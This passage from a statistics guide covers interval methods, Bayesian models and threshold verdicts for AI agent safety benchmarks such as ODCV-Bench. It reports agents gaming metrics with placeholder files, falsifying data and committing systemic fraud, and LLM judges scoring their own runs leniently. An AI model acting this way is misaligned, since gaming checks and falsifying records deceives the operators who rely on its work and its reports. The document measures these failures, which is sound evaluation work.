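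*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), which credits the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, applies these calculations to eight suites of harmful prompts. Seven have at least the 299 prompts needed for an upper limit of 1%, but even the largest, with 2,100, has fewer than the 2,995 needed for 0.1%. A model that responds harmfully to one prompt in a thousand would have a 73% chance of giving no harmful responses to StrongREJECT's 313 prompts.

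Those figures treat the prompts as roughly independent. An agent benchmark with a few dozen scenarios can support claims about common violations but not about rare ones.

### One violating scenario in twenty

Suppose an agent breaks a rule in every run of one scenario and never in the other 19. Its violation rate is 5%, and the percentile interval is 0% to 15%.

Both limits are too low. The interval includes zero, although the agent has already committed violations. It also excludes 20%, although an agent with that violation rate has a 7% chance of violating rules in at most one of 20 scenarios.

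When k scenarios have violations, the upper limit of the exact interval is the violation rate q at which k or fewer violating scenarios would occur only 2.5% of the time. The lower limit is the rate at which k or more would occur only 2.5% of the time. For one violating scenario in 20, the interval is about 0.1% to 25%.

If only one of the five runs in that scenario were a violation, the rate would be 1% and the percentile interval would be 0% to 3%. The exact interval for q would still be 0.1% to 25%. Its upper limit also holds for the violation rate per run, but the analyst has to divide its lower limit by the number of runs per scenario, which gives 0.03%, because a violating scenario may contain just one violation.

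The same problem affects larger data sets with few events. Two of the 508 attacks on Llama-3.3-70B succeeded with stored approvals, and Zhang and colleagues report an interval of 0.0 to 1.1 percentage points for the increase. An exact interval for the success rate would be 0.05% to 1.4% if the attacks were treated as independent, and probably wider if it accounted for their shared tasks.

### Intervals with an effective sample size

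Counting only whether a scenario contains a violation discards information when violating scenarios also have clean runs. Survey statisticians faced a similar problem with rare conditions in samples of households and neighbourhoods. Graubard and Korn (1998), in *Confidence intervals for proportions with small expected number of positive counts*, proposed keeping the exact interval but changing its inputs. They applied this method to the prevalence of HIV and of cocaine use. In their limited simulations, it had better coverage than intervals based on a normal or Poisson approximation.

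The analyst replaces the number of runs with the effective sample size n and the number of violations with x = np, where p is the observed rate. Neither has to be a whole number, so the limits come from the beta distribution:

lower limit = 2.5th percentile of Beta(x, n − x + 1)

upper limit = 97.5th percentile of Beta(x + 1, n − x)

The Wilson interval from the previous section uses the same effective sample size. *A note on Wilson coverage intervals for proportions estimated from complex samples* defines it by an equation that also explains why it doesn't collapse at zero. A candidate rate P belongs in the interval if

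(p − P)² ≤ z² × P(1 − P)/n

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The right-hand side uses the variance at the candidate rate P, not at the observed rate p. When p is zero, the condition becomes P ≤ z²/(n + z²). With n = 40, the upper limit is 8.8%, almost the same as the exact one.

For independent observations, the exact interval's coverage never falls below 95%. The Wilson interval is usually a little narrower, but Anglin found that its coverage could drop to 89% in an extreme case with 11 observations and a true accuracy of 95%.

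Neither formula corrects for clustering unless the analyst supplies the right n. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports Wilson intervals for robot policies that run 20 times on each of ten tasks. With n = 200, a violation rate of 15% has an interval of 11% to 21%. For a claim about new tasks, if r were 0.3, using an effective n and the t correction would widen the interval to 6% to 35%. In Anglin's simulation with about 30 texts per person, an interval closely related to Wilson's had only about 65% coverage when calculated without accounting for the grouping.

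### When the intraclass correlation is unknown

The effective sample size depends on the intraclass correlation r, and data with few violations provide almost no information about r. With no violations, the variance is zero both within and between scenarios, so the estimate of r is undefined. With one violating scenario and two runs per scenario, the estimate is 1 if both runs are violations and 0 if only one is, so it depends on a single label. For 20 scenarios, the effective sample size is 19 in the first case and 39 in the second.

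An analyst can use an estimate of r from other agents on the same benchmark and divide the number of runs by the design effect. The table shows the exact upper limit for 40 scenarios without violations under different assumptions. It omits the t correction because no standard error is estimated from these data.

| Assumed r | 2 runs per scenario | 20 runs per scenario |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5% | 0.5% |
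| 0.12 | 5.0% | 1.5% |
| 0.40 | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| 0.65 | 7.3% | 6.0% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 8.8% |

With two runs per scenario, the upper limit changes little as the assumed r varies from 0.40 to 0.82, the range found for other models on ODCV-Bench. With 20 runs, the choice of r can change the limit several times over. The effective sample size is also only an approximation. For r = 0.65, calculating the limit directly from the probability of 40 clean pairs gives 6.6%, so the figure of 7.3% is slightly conservative.

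Borrowing r from a less safe agent assumes that a safe agent's rare violations cluster the same way as the less safe agent's frequent ones. They might cluster more, if the safe agent commits a violation every time it runs one unusual scenario, or less, if its violations are isolated. Setting r to 1 avoids this assumption and gives the bound for clean scenarios.

*Confidence intervals for proportions estimated from complex sample designs* describes a similar difficulty with a 1999 gambling survey in New Zealand. The two rates to be estimated were 1.3% and 0.5%, and the statisticians had no earlier census or survey to guide them about problem gamblers. They doubted that the simulations by Graubard and Korn applied to their survey, which had small clusters and widely varying weights. Agent benchmarks also differ from large household surveys, so intervals with good coverage in those simulations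 may not have it for agent benchmarks.

### The pseudo-count bootstrap

The correction Anglin tested adds artificial observations so that the data always contain both outcomes. For independent data, the analyst adds one violation and one non-violation, then computes the percentile interval as usual. Coverage was roughly 95% or more at all tested sample sizes, with true accuracies from 50% to 95%. Adding two of each pulled the interval too far towards 50%, which reduced coverage to as low as 25% in some small samples.

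For clustered data, the artificial pair is added as one extra scenario. For Claude-Opus-4.7, resampling from the resulting 41 scenarios gives an interval of 0% to 3.7%. This interval is no longer degenerate, but its upper limit is less than half the exact interval's. If the agent always broke the rules in 5% of scenarios and never in the rest, the benchmark would record no violations 13% of the time, and the interval would then exclude the true rate of 5%.

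The problem gets worse with more runs per scenario. If each of the 40 clean scenarios had 20 runs, the artificial scenario would still have only two, and the upper limit would drop to 0.4%, about the same as treating all 800 runs as independent. The artificial scenario's small weight probably also helps explain why this correction worked better in Anglin's simulations with three texts per person than with 30.

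A possible remedy is to add two artificial scenarios of normal size, one with violations in every run and one with none. If each real scenario also has violations in every run or in none, this is equivalent to the version for independent data, with each scenario counted as one observation. Anglin did not test it on clustered data or at violation rates below 5%.

The table compares the methods on Claude-Opus-4.7's results and on the example of one violating scenario in 20, with two runs per scenario.

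| Method | 0 of 40 scenarios | 1 of 20 scenarios, both runs |
|---|---|---|
| Percentile bootstrap | 0 to 0% | 0 to 15% |
| Exact, counting scenarios | 0 to 8.8% | 0.1 to 25% |
| Wilson, counting scenarios | 0 to 8.8% | 0.9 to 24% |
| Exact, effective n from the data | undefined | 0.1 to 28% |
| Wilson, effective n from the data | undefined | 0.8 to 26% |
| Pseudo-count, one artificial scenario with two runs | 0 to 3.7% | 0 to 19% |
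| Pseudo-count, two artificial scenarios of normal size | 0 to 7.1% | 0 to 23% |

When a benchmark shows few or no violations, the exact interval on the number of violating scenarios is the safest default because it requires no estimate of r. However, it counts a scenario with one violation in 20 runs the same as one with 20 violations.

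## Hierarchical Bayesian models as an alternative

Unlike the exact interval, a hierarchical model uses the number of violations in every scenario. It also estimates the violation rate and the intraclass correlation r together, so uncertainty about r carries over into the interval for the rate. But the analyst has to assume a distribution for the differences between scenarios and state in advance how large those differences are likely to be.

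### The beta-binomial model

The model describes how the data arise in three steps:

1. Each scenario i has its own violation probability pᵢ.
2. These probabilities come from a common distribution, Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ)).
3. Given pᵢ, each run of the scenario is a coin toss that gives a violation with probability pᵢ.

The parameter θ is the mean of the common distribution, and so the violation rate for new scenarios. The concentration d sets how much scenarios differ, and r = 1/(1 + d). If d is close to zero, the agent breaks the rule almost always or almost never in any given scenario, while a very large d gives all scenarios nearly the same violation probability.

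A Bayesian analysis also needs a prior, a distribution describing which values of θ and d are plausible before seeing the data. Combining the prior with the data gives an updated distribution, the posterior. The range between the posterior's 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles is a 95% credible interval. Given the model and the prior, the true rate has a 95% probability of being inside it. A 95% confidence interval can't be interpreted this way for a single data set, but researchers can test the coverage of both kinds of interval in the same way.

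Bowyer and colleagues use a uniform prior for θ and an exponential prior with mean 1 for d. They supply about 20 lines of Python that need only the number of violations and runs in each scenario:

1. Draw 10,000 pairs of θ and d from the prior.
2. For each pair, calculate the probability of the observed counts. With a = dθ and b = d(1 − θ), the probability of v violations in m runs is C(m, v) × B(a + v, b + m − v)/B(a, b), where C is the number of ways to choose v runs out of m and B is the beta function. Multiply these probabilities over all scenarios.
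3. Draw values of θ from the 10,000, with replacement, in proportion to the products from step 2.
4. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the drawn values.

For Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview on ODCV-Bench, this model gives an interval of about 30% to 58%, nearly the same as the published bootstrap interval of 30.0% to 57.5%. For Claude-Opus-4.7, which had no violations, the interval runs from just above zero to 6.7%. This upper limit is lower than the exact limit of 8.8% because the model averages over many values of r instead of assuming r = 1. In this case, the weight each value gets depends largely on the prior.

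### Partial pooling

The model also estimates each scenario's own violation probability. With θ and d known, the estimate is

(vᵢ + dθ)/(mᵢ + d)

The model's estimate for each scenario is a weighted average of the scenario's observed violation rate and the overall rate. Statisticians call this partial pooling because it lies between treating every scenario separately and treating them all as the same. Estimates for scenarios with few runs move furthest towards the overall rate.

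Gemini's rate of 43.75% and r of 0.65 give d = 0.54. A scenario with violations in both runs then has an estimated violation probability of 88% rather than 100%, and a scenario with none has one of 9% rather than 0%. If r were only 0.12, these estimates would be 56% and 34%, because two runs would give little information about how one scenario differs from the rest.

Partial pooling helps identify the scenarios in which an agent commits violations most often. For a claim about new scenarios, the analyst should use the posterior of θ, because the average of the estimated pᵢ describes only the scenarios already in the benchmark. The interval for that average is therefore narrower than the interval for θ.

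### The logistic version

A logistic model replaces the beta distribution with a normal distribution on the log-odds scale:

log(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)) = μ + uᵢ, with uᵢ drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ

Here μ is the intercept and uᵢ is the scenario effect. This version is harder to fit but easier to extend. For ODCV-Bench, an analyst could add a term for the Mandated wording, so that its effect is not treated as random variation between runs. Other terms could represent domains or scenario families.

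In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute present a framework and a software package for hierarchical Bayesian models. The package estimates the posterior by Markov chain Monte Carlo, which moves step by step through plausible parameter values. Luettgau and colleagues recommend four separate chains, each with 2,000 warm-up steps and 2,000 to 4,000 further draws. The analyst then checks that the chains agree and that the sampler reports few or no numerical failures. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses hierarchical Bayesian models to check whether ending an evaluation early would have changed its conclusions.

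In the logistic version, converting the intercept alone to a probability gives the violation probability of the median scenario, which can differ greatly from the average rate over all scenarios. If the fitted model has μ = −2 and σ = 3, the median scenario's probability is 1/(1 + e²), or 11.9%. The average is 28.3%, because about a quarter of scenarios have probabilities above 50% and pull it up. An analyst who used the 11.9% figure would report that the agent was well below a 25% limit, even though its average rate exceeded that limit.

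The correct calculation averages over the scenario effect:

1. Take one posterior draw of μ and σ.
2. Simulate several thousand new scenario effects from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
3. Add μ to each, convert each sum to a probability and average the probabilities.
4. Repeat for every posterior draw and take the percentiles of the averages.

The gap between the two numbers depends on σ. At σ = 0.5 the average would be 12.9%, only one point above the converted intercept. But a σ of 3 is realistic for agents, since it corresponds to an r of about 0.52 in this example. The beta-binomial model avoids the problem because θ is already an average of probabilities.

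### What the simulations test

Bowyer and colleagues tested the beta-binomial model on simulated questions in groups, where each group corresponds to a scenario. They drew 100 true rates from a uniform distribution and generated 200 data sets for each rate at each of four sizes, from 3 to 100 questions. Of the methods they compared, only the Bayesian model with groups had correct coverage at every size.

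This is weaker evidence for the model than it seems, because the simulation drew θ and d from the model's own prior distributions. 95% credible intervals are then mathematically guaranteed to contain the true value in 95% of data sets on average. The simulation therefore shows that the competing methods fail and that the code works, but it doesn't test how the model performs when its assumptions are wrong.

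Bowyer and colleagues partly addressed this with further simulations. They drew the true rates from distributions concentrated around 17%, 50% or 83%, or fixed them at 50%, 80% or 95%, and kept the uniform prior in the analysis. Coverage stayed close to the target. But they always drew d from the same exponential distribution that the model used, so these simulations don't show what happens when the prior for the differences between scenarios is wrong. The comparison also left out the small-sample corrections for clustered data described earlier, such as the Wilson interval with an effective sample size. It included only the ordinary Wilson interval, which assumes independent questions.

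*Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton, 2024) compares a Bayesian beta-binomial model with a bootstrap that resamples test items within fixed tasks. In its invented example, two AI systems answer 200, 10,000 and 20,000 questions in three tasks. System A gets half the questions in each task right. System B does the same on the two large tasks but scores 57.5% on the small one, where its true accuracy is 52.5%. The bootstrap interval for A's average accuracy minus B's runs from −5.9 to 1.0 points, which leaves unclear which system is better. The Bayesian interval runs from −2.1 to −0.3 points and correctly favours B.

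The prior accounts for that success. For each system and task, it carries as much weight as about 4,000 answers, with an accuracy of 50% for A and 52.5% for B, so it already favours B. On the small task it outweighs the 200 real answers by 20 to 1. If the priors for both systems were centred on 50%, the interval would run from roughly −1.0 to 0.7 points and would no longer favour either system. The example shows that correct prior knowledge helps, but a safety team rarely has such knowledge about a new agent.

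Longjohn and colleagues also applied both methods to VTAB, a benchmark of 19 image tasks with between 711 and 73,728 test images each. They simulated individual answers to match the published accuracies and used a prior that favoured no system. Both methods put the leading system's average accuracy at 68.0%, with 83.4% intervals of 67.8–68.1% from the bootstrap and 67.7–68.2% from the Bayesian model. With this much data, the choice of method hardly matters. Both intervals treat the 19 tasks as fixed, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better for claims about new tasks.

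### The comparison on agent data

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, presented at ICML 2026, uses real evaluation data to compare naive confidence intervals, a bootstrap of individual items, a cluster bootstrap and hierarchical Bayesian models. The data come from question-answering benchmarks and one agent benchmark, on which the study also varied the amount of data to see how each method performs when data are scarce.

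The naive intervals and the item bootstrap gave biased performance estimates that could make two AI models look different when they are not. The cluster bootstrap accounted for the grouping, but its point estimates shifted substantially with the amount of data. The hierarchical models gave the most stable estimates on the agent benchmark. Their estimate of how reasoning affects performance was four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the cluster bootstrap's. Other teams can repeat the analysis on their own data with the HiBayES package, which implements all the study's models.

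As with the choice of weights, what counts as bias depends on the quantity a team wants to estimate. In an example from Luettgau and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The raw average is close to the reasoning score because most questions test reasoning. Their hierarchical model puts overall performance midway between the two scores. Averaging the two domain scores would also give the midpoint, without a Bayesian model.

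Stable estimates can still have confidence intervals with poor coverage. Partial pooling and priors pull estimates towards a common value, which makes them more stable whether or not that value is correct. Suppose more reasoning raises a violation rate by 20 points, and estimates from small data sets vary between 4 and 36 points. A method that divides every estimate by four would return values between 1 and 9 points, a range that is a quarter as wide but excludes the true effect. The hierarchical models in the ICML study may well be stable because they make sensible use of information from similar tasks, but showing that their intervals are also reliable would take repeated studies with a known true effect.

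The stability result matters less for a plain violation rate than for the effect of reasoning. When all scenarios have the same number of runs, the cluster bootstrap keeps the observed rate as the point estimate, which is unbiased for new scenarios of the same kind. This estimate varies more in small samples because small samples differ more from one another.

### Priors for the differences between scenarios

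The usual criticism of Bayesian methods is that the prior is subjective. Luettgau and colleagues reply that the analyst states the prior openly, so others can challenge it. They recommend mildly informative priors and a prior predictive check, in which the analyst simulates data from the prior alone and checks that the results are plausible.

Such a check is especially important for the prior on the differences between scenarios. The priors in published models, which an analyst might copy, suit very different data. The table converts three of these priors to the intraclass correlation each implies. The second figure assumes an average rate of 25%.

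| Source | Prior | Median r before any data |
|---|---|---|
| Bowyer and colleagues, grouped questions | d exponential with mean 1 | 0.59 |
| Luettgau and colleagues, coding and reasoning domains | σ half-normal with scale 0.1 | about 0.001 |
| Longjohn and colleagues, image tasks | both beta parameters exponential with mean 10,000 | 0.00006 |

Most of the agent data described earlier had an r of 0.3 or more, which fits the first prior. However, that prior gives an r below 0.12 a probability of less than 0.1%, and one study of irreversible damage found values that low. The other two priors assume that groups are almost identical. This does little harm when each group has hundreds or thousands of items, because the data can outweigh the prior, but an agent benchmark has far fewer runs per scenario.

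A prior predictive check would reveal the problem. With σ = 0.1 and a median scenario at 27%, 95% of simulated scenarios have violation probabilities between 23% and 31%. That range is too narrow, because an agent can break a rule in every run of some scenarios and never in others. For a logistic model of agent violations, a half-normal prior with a scale around 3 would be a more sensible starting point.

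### A sensitivity check with ten scenarios

How much the prior matters also depends on the data. The next table applies the beta-binomial model to three invented benchmarks with ten scenarios each. The first is the example used throughout, with 18 violations in 20 runs for each of three scenarios and none in the other seven. The second has only two runs per scenario, with violations in both runs of three scenarios and none in the other seven. The third has 20 runs per scenario and no violations. The prior for the violation rate is always uniform, and only the prior for the differences between scenarios changes.

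| Prior for differences between scenarios | 54 violations in 200 runs | 6 violations in 20 runs | 0 violations in 200 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| d exponential with mean 1 | 6–43% | 10–59% | 0–19% |
| r uniform between 0 and 1 | 6–43% | 10–59% | 0–19% |
| Both beta parameters exponential with mean 10,000 | 6–40% | 15–52% | 0–1.8% |

The first two priors are reasonable for agents and give the same intervals to the nearest percentage point. The third prior changes little in the first benchmark, where 20 runs per scenario show beyond doubt that scenarios differ. In the benchmark with two runs per scenario, the data favour complete agreement between runs over complete independence by a factor of about 600, but the third prior gives odds of more than a million to one against r exceeding 0.1. The model therefore treats all 20 runs in that benchmark as independent, and its interval is too narrow.

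The prior has its largest effect when there are no violations. For the same data, the upper limit is 19% under the first two priors and 1.8% under the third. Even 19% may be too low, since the exact limit for ten scenarios without violations is 31%. An agent that always breaks the rule in a quarter of scenarios has a 6% chance of showing no violations in a sample of ten. So the model can produce an interval when the bootstrap can't, but when there are no violations, the interval mostly reflects the analyst's assumption about r.

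The first column shows another weakness, which remains under all of these priors. The observed rate is 27%, but under the first prior the model's average estimate is only 21%. If the three bad scenarios each had 20 violations in 20 runs instead of 18, the observed rate would rise by three points to 30%. The model's estimate would rise by 11 points to about 32%, and its interval would become 10% to 59%.

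This happens because the beta distribution has only two parameters, so its shape near 100% also affects its average. When the bad scenarios include a few harmless runs, the fitted distribution has fewer probabilities very close to 100%, which lowers the estimated average for all scenarios. Real agents' violation probabilities may not follow a beta distribution. Comparing the model's estimate with the observed rate can reveal the mismatch, and a gap of several points is a reason to try another distribution or return to the bootstrap.

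### Choosing between the model and the bootstrap

A hierarchical Bayesian model is most useful when the data have structure that a simple bootstrap can't use. It can handle different numbers of runs, several levels of grouping and conditions such as wording in one analysis, and its interval doesn't shrink to zero width when every outcome is the same. It can also help when the grouping of test items is unknown. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) infers groups of similar prompts from numerical representations of their text. The inferred groups matched human judgements of similarity, and including them could change conclusions about which AI models performed better and how certain the results were. A similar method might find near-copies among hand-written scenarios, although 40 scenarios offer little data for it.

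The bootstrap needs no prior and no assumption about how violation probabilities are distributed, and a reader can check it without knowing Bayesian statistics. But it needs more scenarios than a hierarchical model, and it fails when violations are rare or absent. Practitioners haven't settled on either approach. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), a statistics toolkit for AI evaluation, keeps to non-Bayesian methods overall but acknowledges that one of its recommended intervals is evidence for Bayesian methods.

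For a plain violation rate on about 40 scenarios, the bootstrap is enough unless violations are rare, and the beta-binomial model is a useful second calculation. With around ten scenarios, neither should be used alone. A team that uses the model should report the interval under at least two priors for r, one of which allows values close to 1. If a claim holds under one plausible prior and fails under another, the benchmark doesn't have enough scenarios to support it.

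## Testing one violation rate against a threshold

A threshold claim is a claim that an agent's violation rate is above or below a limit, such as 25%. To test it, the analyst has to compare the limit with the whole confidence interval, not just the observed rate.

### Three verdicts

The comparison can have three results:

- Above the limit, if the whole interval lies above it.
- Below the limit, if the whole interval lies below it.
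- Undecided, if the interval contains the limit.

When the true violation rate is below the threshold, the only wrong verdict is "above". If a 95% interval misses equally often on both sides, this happens in at most 2.5% of studies. Wrong verdicts are rare, but a benchmark with few scenarios will often leave the question undecided.

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) uses the same three verdicts, called pass, fail and inconclusive, to check whether an agent got worse after an update. Its intervals treat runs as independent, which is correct for a test of one fixed scenario. Its experiments cover 7,605 runs but only three scenarios, so the verdicts don't generalize to new scenarios.

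A verdict can be undecided because of statistical uncertainty or because the audit is incomplete. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), which proposes an audit protocol for AI research agents, labels inconclusive results as one or the other. Running more scenarios reduces statistical uncertainty, but if runs crashed or labels are missing, researchers need to repair the study.

### The 25% level in ODCV-Bench

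The abstract of ODCV-Bench compares models against a violation rate of 25%, and nine of the 12 models have observed rates at or above it. The table compares 25% with the intervals that Li and colleagues published. Claude-Opus-4.7 had no violations, so its bootstrap interval has no width, and the table uses their exact bound instead.

| Model | Violation rate | 95% interval | Verdict at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
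| Claude-Opus-4.7 | 0.0% | 0–8.8% | below |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 16.2% | 7.8–26.0% | undecided |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.2% | 10.0–33.8% | undecided |
| GLM-5.1 | 25.0% | 13.8–37.5% | undecided |
| Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | 28.8% | 16.2–42.5% | undecided |
| gpt-oss-20b | 28.8% | 17.5–41.2% | undecided |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 33.8% | 22.5–46.2% | undecided |
| Minimax-M2.7 | 35.9% | 22.4–49.4% | undecided |
| gpt-oss-120b | 36.2% | 23.8–50.0% | undecided |
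| Qwen3.6-27B | 43.8% | 30.0–57.5% | above |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview | 43.8% | 30.0–57.5% | above |
| Grok-4.20 | 62.8% | 48.7–76.2% | above |

Only three models are clearly above 25%, one is below and eight are undecided. Replacing the bootstrap intervals with t intervals on scenario averages gives the same verdicts for all 11 models with violations. These verdicts apply to each model separately, and a claim about the majority of models needs its own calculation.

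A model with an undecided verdict may have a true rate far from 25%. Minimax-M2.7's rate could be anywhere from slightly below the limit to almost twice the limit. GLM-5.1 had 20 violations in 80 runs, which is exactly 25%. One fewer violation would have reduced the number of models at or above 25% from nine to eight, but GLM-5.1's verdict would still have been undecided.

The interval can also be used to test other limits. The verdict is undecided if the limit falls inside the interval and clear otherwise. For Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview, the verdict is "above" for every limit below 30%.

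### One-sided bounds

The one-sided limit described earlier for benchmarks without violations can also be calculated when there are violations, again with the whole 5% of error on one side. A regulator who wants to know whether an agent's violation rate exceeds 25% needs only a lower bound, and a developer who wants to show that the rate is below 25% needs only an upper bound.

With a normal approximation, the one-sided 95% bound lies 1.645 standard errors from the estimate, instead of 1.96 for a two-sided interval. With a t bound and 40 scenarios, the multiplier is 1.68 instead of 2.02. With the bootstrap, the one-sided lower bound is the 5th percentile of the resampled rates instead of the 2.5th.

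A one-sided bound makes a clear verdict easier to reach only because it accepts a higher risk of error in that direction, up to 5% instead of 2.5%. A team that computes both one-sided bounds and reports whichever gives a clear verdict is in effect using a 90% interval.

### Who has to prove what

Suppose an operator accepts a violation rate of up to 25%. Under one rule, the operator deploys an agent unless the benchmark shows that its rate is above 25%. Under a stricter rule, the operator deploys it only if the benchmark shows that its rate is below 25%. The rules lead to different decisions only when the benchmark shows neither. GPT-5.5's interval of 10.0% to 33.8% includes 25%, so the agent would pass under the first rule and fail under the second.

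Failing to show that an agent is unsafe is weak evidence of safety, particularly on a small benchmark. Suppose an agent always breaks the rule in 40% of all scenarios and never in the rest. An operator who deploys it unless an exact one-sided bound shows that its violation rate is above 25% would deploy it 83% of the time after testing ten scenarios, and 44% of the time after testing 40.

That rule also rewards developers for testing less, because a wider interval makes it harder to prove that the agent is unsafe.

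Requiring proof of safety reverses the incentive, but it can block safe agents. Ten scenarios can't show that a rate is below 25% even with no violations, because the exact one-sided upper limit is then 26%. With 40 scenarios, an agent passes if at most five contain a violation. An agent that breaks the rule in 10% of scenarios would pass 79% of the time.

The right burden of proof depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Blocking a safe agent for another round of tests usually does less harm than deploying one that falsifies medical records, which favours requiring proof of safety before deployment. A researcher who publicly claims that a model exceeds a limit should prove that it does.

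A rule can also require more evidence for one verdict than for another. In the tests described in *Rigel-Ladon* (2026), a paper on a model that selects one of several options, a pass usually needs the whole 95% interval to lie on the safe side of the threshold. A point estimate on the wrong side is enough for a fail, and any other result is inconclusive.

With a limit of 25% on ODCV-Bench, this rule would pass Claude-Opus-4.7, fail the eight models with observed rates above 25%, and give inconclusive results for Llama-4-Maverick, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1. The rule gives fewer inconclusive results, but a fail no longer shows that the true rate is above the limit, because an agent with a true rate just below it would fail in almost half of all studies. That may be acceptable if a fail only leads to further tests.

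### A borderline case

The results for gpt-oss-120b show how much the choice of method can matter. It committed violations under both wordings in 10 scenarios, under one wording in 9 and under neither in 21. That makes 29 violations in 80 runs, a violation rate of 36.25%.

The published lower limit is 23.8%, so the interval neither confirms nor rules out a violation rate above 25%. A claim in one direction arguably needs only a one-sided bound. The standard error is 6.70 percentage points when calculated from the scenario averages and 6.61 in the bootstrap. The table shows the resulting bounds, all calculated from the published counts.

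| Method | Lower bound | Above 25%? |
|---|---|---|
| Published two-sided bootstrap interval | 23.8% | undecided |
| One-sided t bound | 24.97% | undecided |
| One-sided percentile bootstrap | 25.0% | exactly on the limit |
| One-sided normal approximation to the bootstrap | 25.4% | yes |
| One-sided skewness-adjusted t bound | 25.6% | yes |
| One-sided Wilson bound with effective n | 26.0% | yes |

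With the percentile bootstrap, the verdict could depend on the random seed. About 5.1% of all possible resamples have 20 or fewer violations, which is just enough to put the 5th percentile at 20 violations, or 25.0%. If an analysis draws 10,000 resamples, there is roughly a three in ten chance that fewer than 5% of them have 20 or fewer violations. The bound would then rise one step to 26.25%, changing the verdict to "above".

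A single run can also change the verdict. If one of the nine scenarios with one violation had none instead, all six bounds would be below 25%. If one of the 21 scenarios with no violations had one instead, all five one-sided bounds would be above 25%.

An analyst who had chosen the Wilson bound in advance could report "above 25%", but one who had chosen the t bound could not. When reasonable methods disagree like this, the claim is not robust. The most useful report is "undecided, but close to the threshold", followed by the interval.

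Whether Llama-4-Maverick's rate can be called below 25% also depends on the method. Its one-sided upper bound is 24.2% with the t method, which supports the claim, and 25.7% with the Wilson method, which does not. The t bound is less trustworthy because it tends to be too low when rates are low. The model's six missing runs are another reason for caution, since they could raise its observed rate to 22.5%.

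### Fixing the limit before seeing the data

The threshold should come from the decision at stake. An operator might base it on how many violations reviewers can catch, or on the violation rate of the system the agent would replace. If the analyst chooses the threshold after seeing the results, it may simply reflect them.

ODCV-Bench probably uses its 25% level to summarize results. According to the abstract of a December 2025 version of the paper, nine of 12 models had violation rates between 30% and 50%. The current version covers newer models, only five of which fall in that range, and its abstract uses 25% instead. Such levels are a reasonable way to describe results, but 25% is not an accepted safety limit.

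A statement can still be true if the analyst chooses the limit after seeing the data. If a valid interval lies entirely above 30%, the rate is also above 20% and 25% with at least the same confidence. But the choice of limit can create very different impressions. For gpt-oss-120b, an analyst could correctly report that the rate is above 20%, that it is below 55%, or that the data are inconclusive about whether it exceeds 30%. Fixing the limit in advance prevents the analyst from choosing among these statements based on the results.

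The analyst's other choices can invalidate the error rate as well. Someone who calculates several lower bounds and reports the highest will claim "above" too often. Someone who picks the direction of a one-sided test after seeing the data doubles the risk of a wrong verdict from 5% to 10% when the true rate is exactly at the limit. A team therefore needs to fix more than the limit before the first run:

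- the direction of the claim and the confidence level
- the interval method and the resampling unit
- the weights and the treatment of missing runs
- the definition of a violation, including any severity cutoff

Plans sometimes have to change, for example when a scenario turns out to be broken. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* applies the decision rules that were in force before the audit and lists later amendments with their timing and scope. Agent benchmarks could do the same so readers can see which verdicts followed the original plan.

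### What counts as a violation

The severity cutoff can change the verdict as much as the limit can. On ODCV-Bench's scale, a score of 2 means negligence, 3 means gaming a metric without changing source data, 4 means falsifying data and 5 means systemic fraud. A cutoff of 3 therefore counts placeholder files written to satisfy a check as violations, but not careless mistakes.

The published average severities show which models' violation rates are sensitive to this choice. GPT-5.5 has an average severity of 0.71. Since its 17 violations each scored at least 3, its other runs can average at most 0.1. Llama-4-Maverick has a lower violation rate but an average severity of 1.68. Even if all 12 of its violations scored the maximum of 5, its other runs would average at least 1.0. Counting negligence as a violation could therefore raise Llama-4-Maverick's rate considerably while hardly changing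 GPT-5.5's.

*DMAIC-Bench*, the benchmark for analytical work, shows that the definition of a violation can change the verdict. Its 13 agents took a wrong route at 81% of the points where they should have stopped or changed course, with an interval of 70% to 92%. This criterion counts every forbidden calculation, even if the agent leaves the result out of its report. The expert-reviewed rate mentioned earlier, 47% with an interval of 31% to 61%, covers 11 of the agents and counts only reports that acted on invalid evidence. If the limit is 50%, the first rate is clearly above it and the second is undecided.

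### How far to trust the labels

Bootstrap intervals usually don't account for labeling errors. The labels in ODCV-Bench come from four language models, and Li and colleagues list the lack of human verification as a limitation.

Across all 950 runs, agreement between pairs of judges at the cutoff of 3 ranged from 86.5% for GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 to 95.1% for Claude-Opus-4.7 and Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was 0.81 for the full severity scores.

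This is good agreement, though the percentages overstate it. The panel labelled 31% of runs as violations, and two judges who each flagged 31% at random would agree on 57% of all runs.

Agreement between judges is also weak evidence of accuracy. When two judges disagree about a run, one must be wrong, so the error rates of GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 add up to at least 13.5%. The median of several judges is probably more accurate than the worst single judge, but the judges may share errors that comparing them can't reveal.

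Three of the four judges were more lenient with their own runs than the other judges were. Leaving a judge's own score out of the median changed 6 of 318 labels (1.9%), three for GPT-5.5 and three for Grok-4.20, all from no violation to violation. With the self-judgements included, GPT-5.5's rate would be 17.5% instead of 21.2% and Grok-4.20's would be 59.0% instead of 62.8%, but neither verdict at the 25% threshold would change.

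In all six cases, two judges scored the run at 3 or more and two scored it below 3. In one, the agent was recruiting patients for a clinical trial, and two judges gave a 4 and two gave a 0. Leaving out the self-judge broke the tie. The eight models that are not judges have all four scores, and an even split usually leaves their median below 3. A single label can decide the verdict for gpt-oss-120b, so one such tie could matter.

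### Correcting for judge errors

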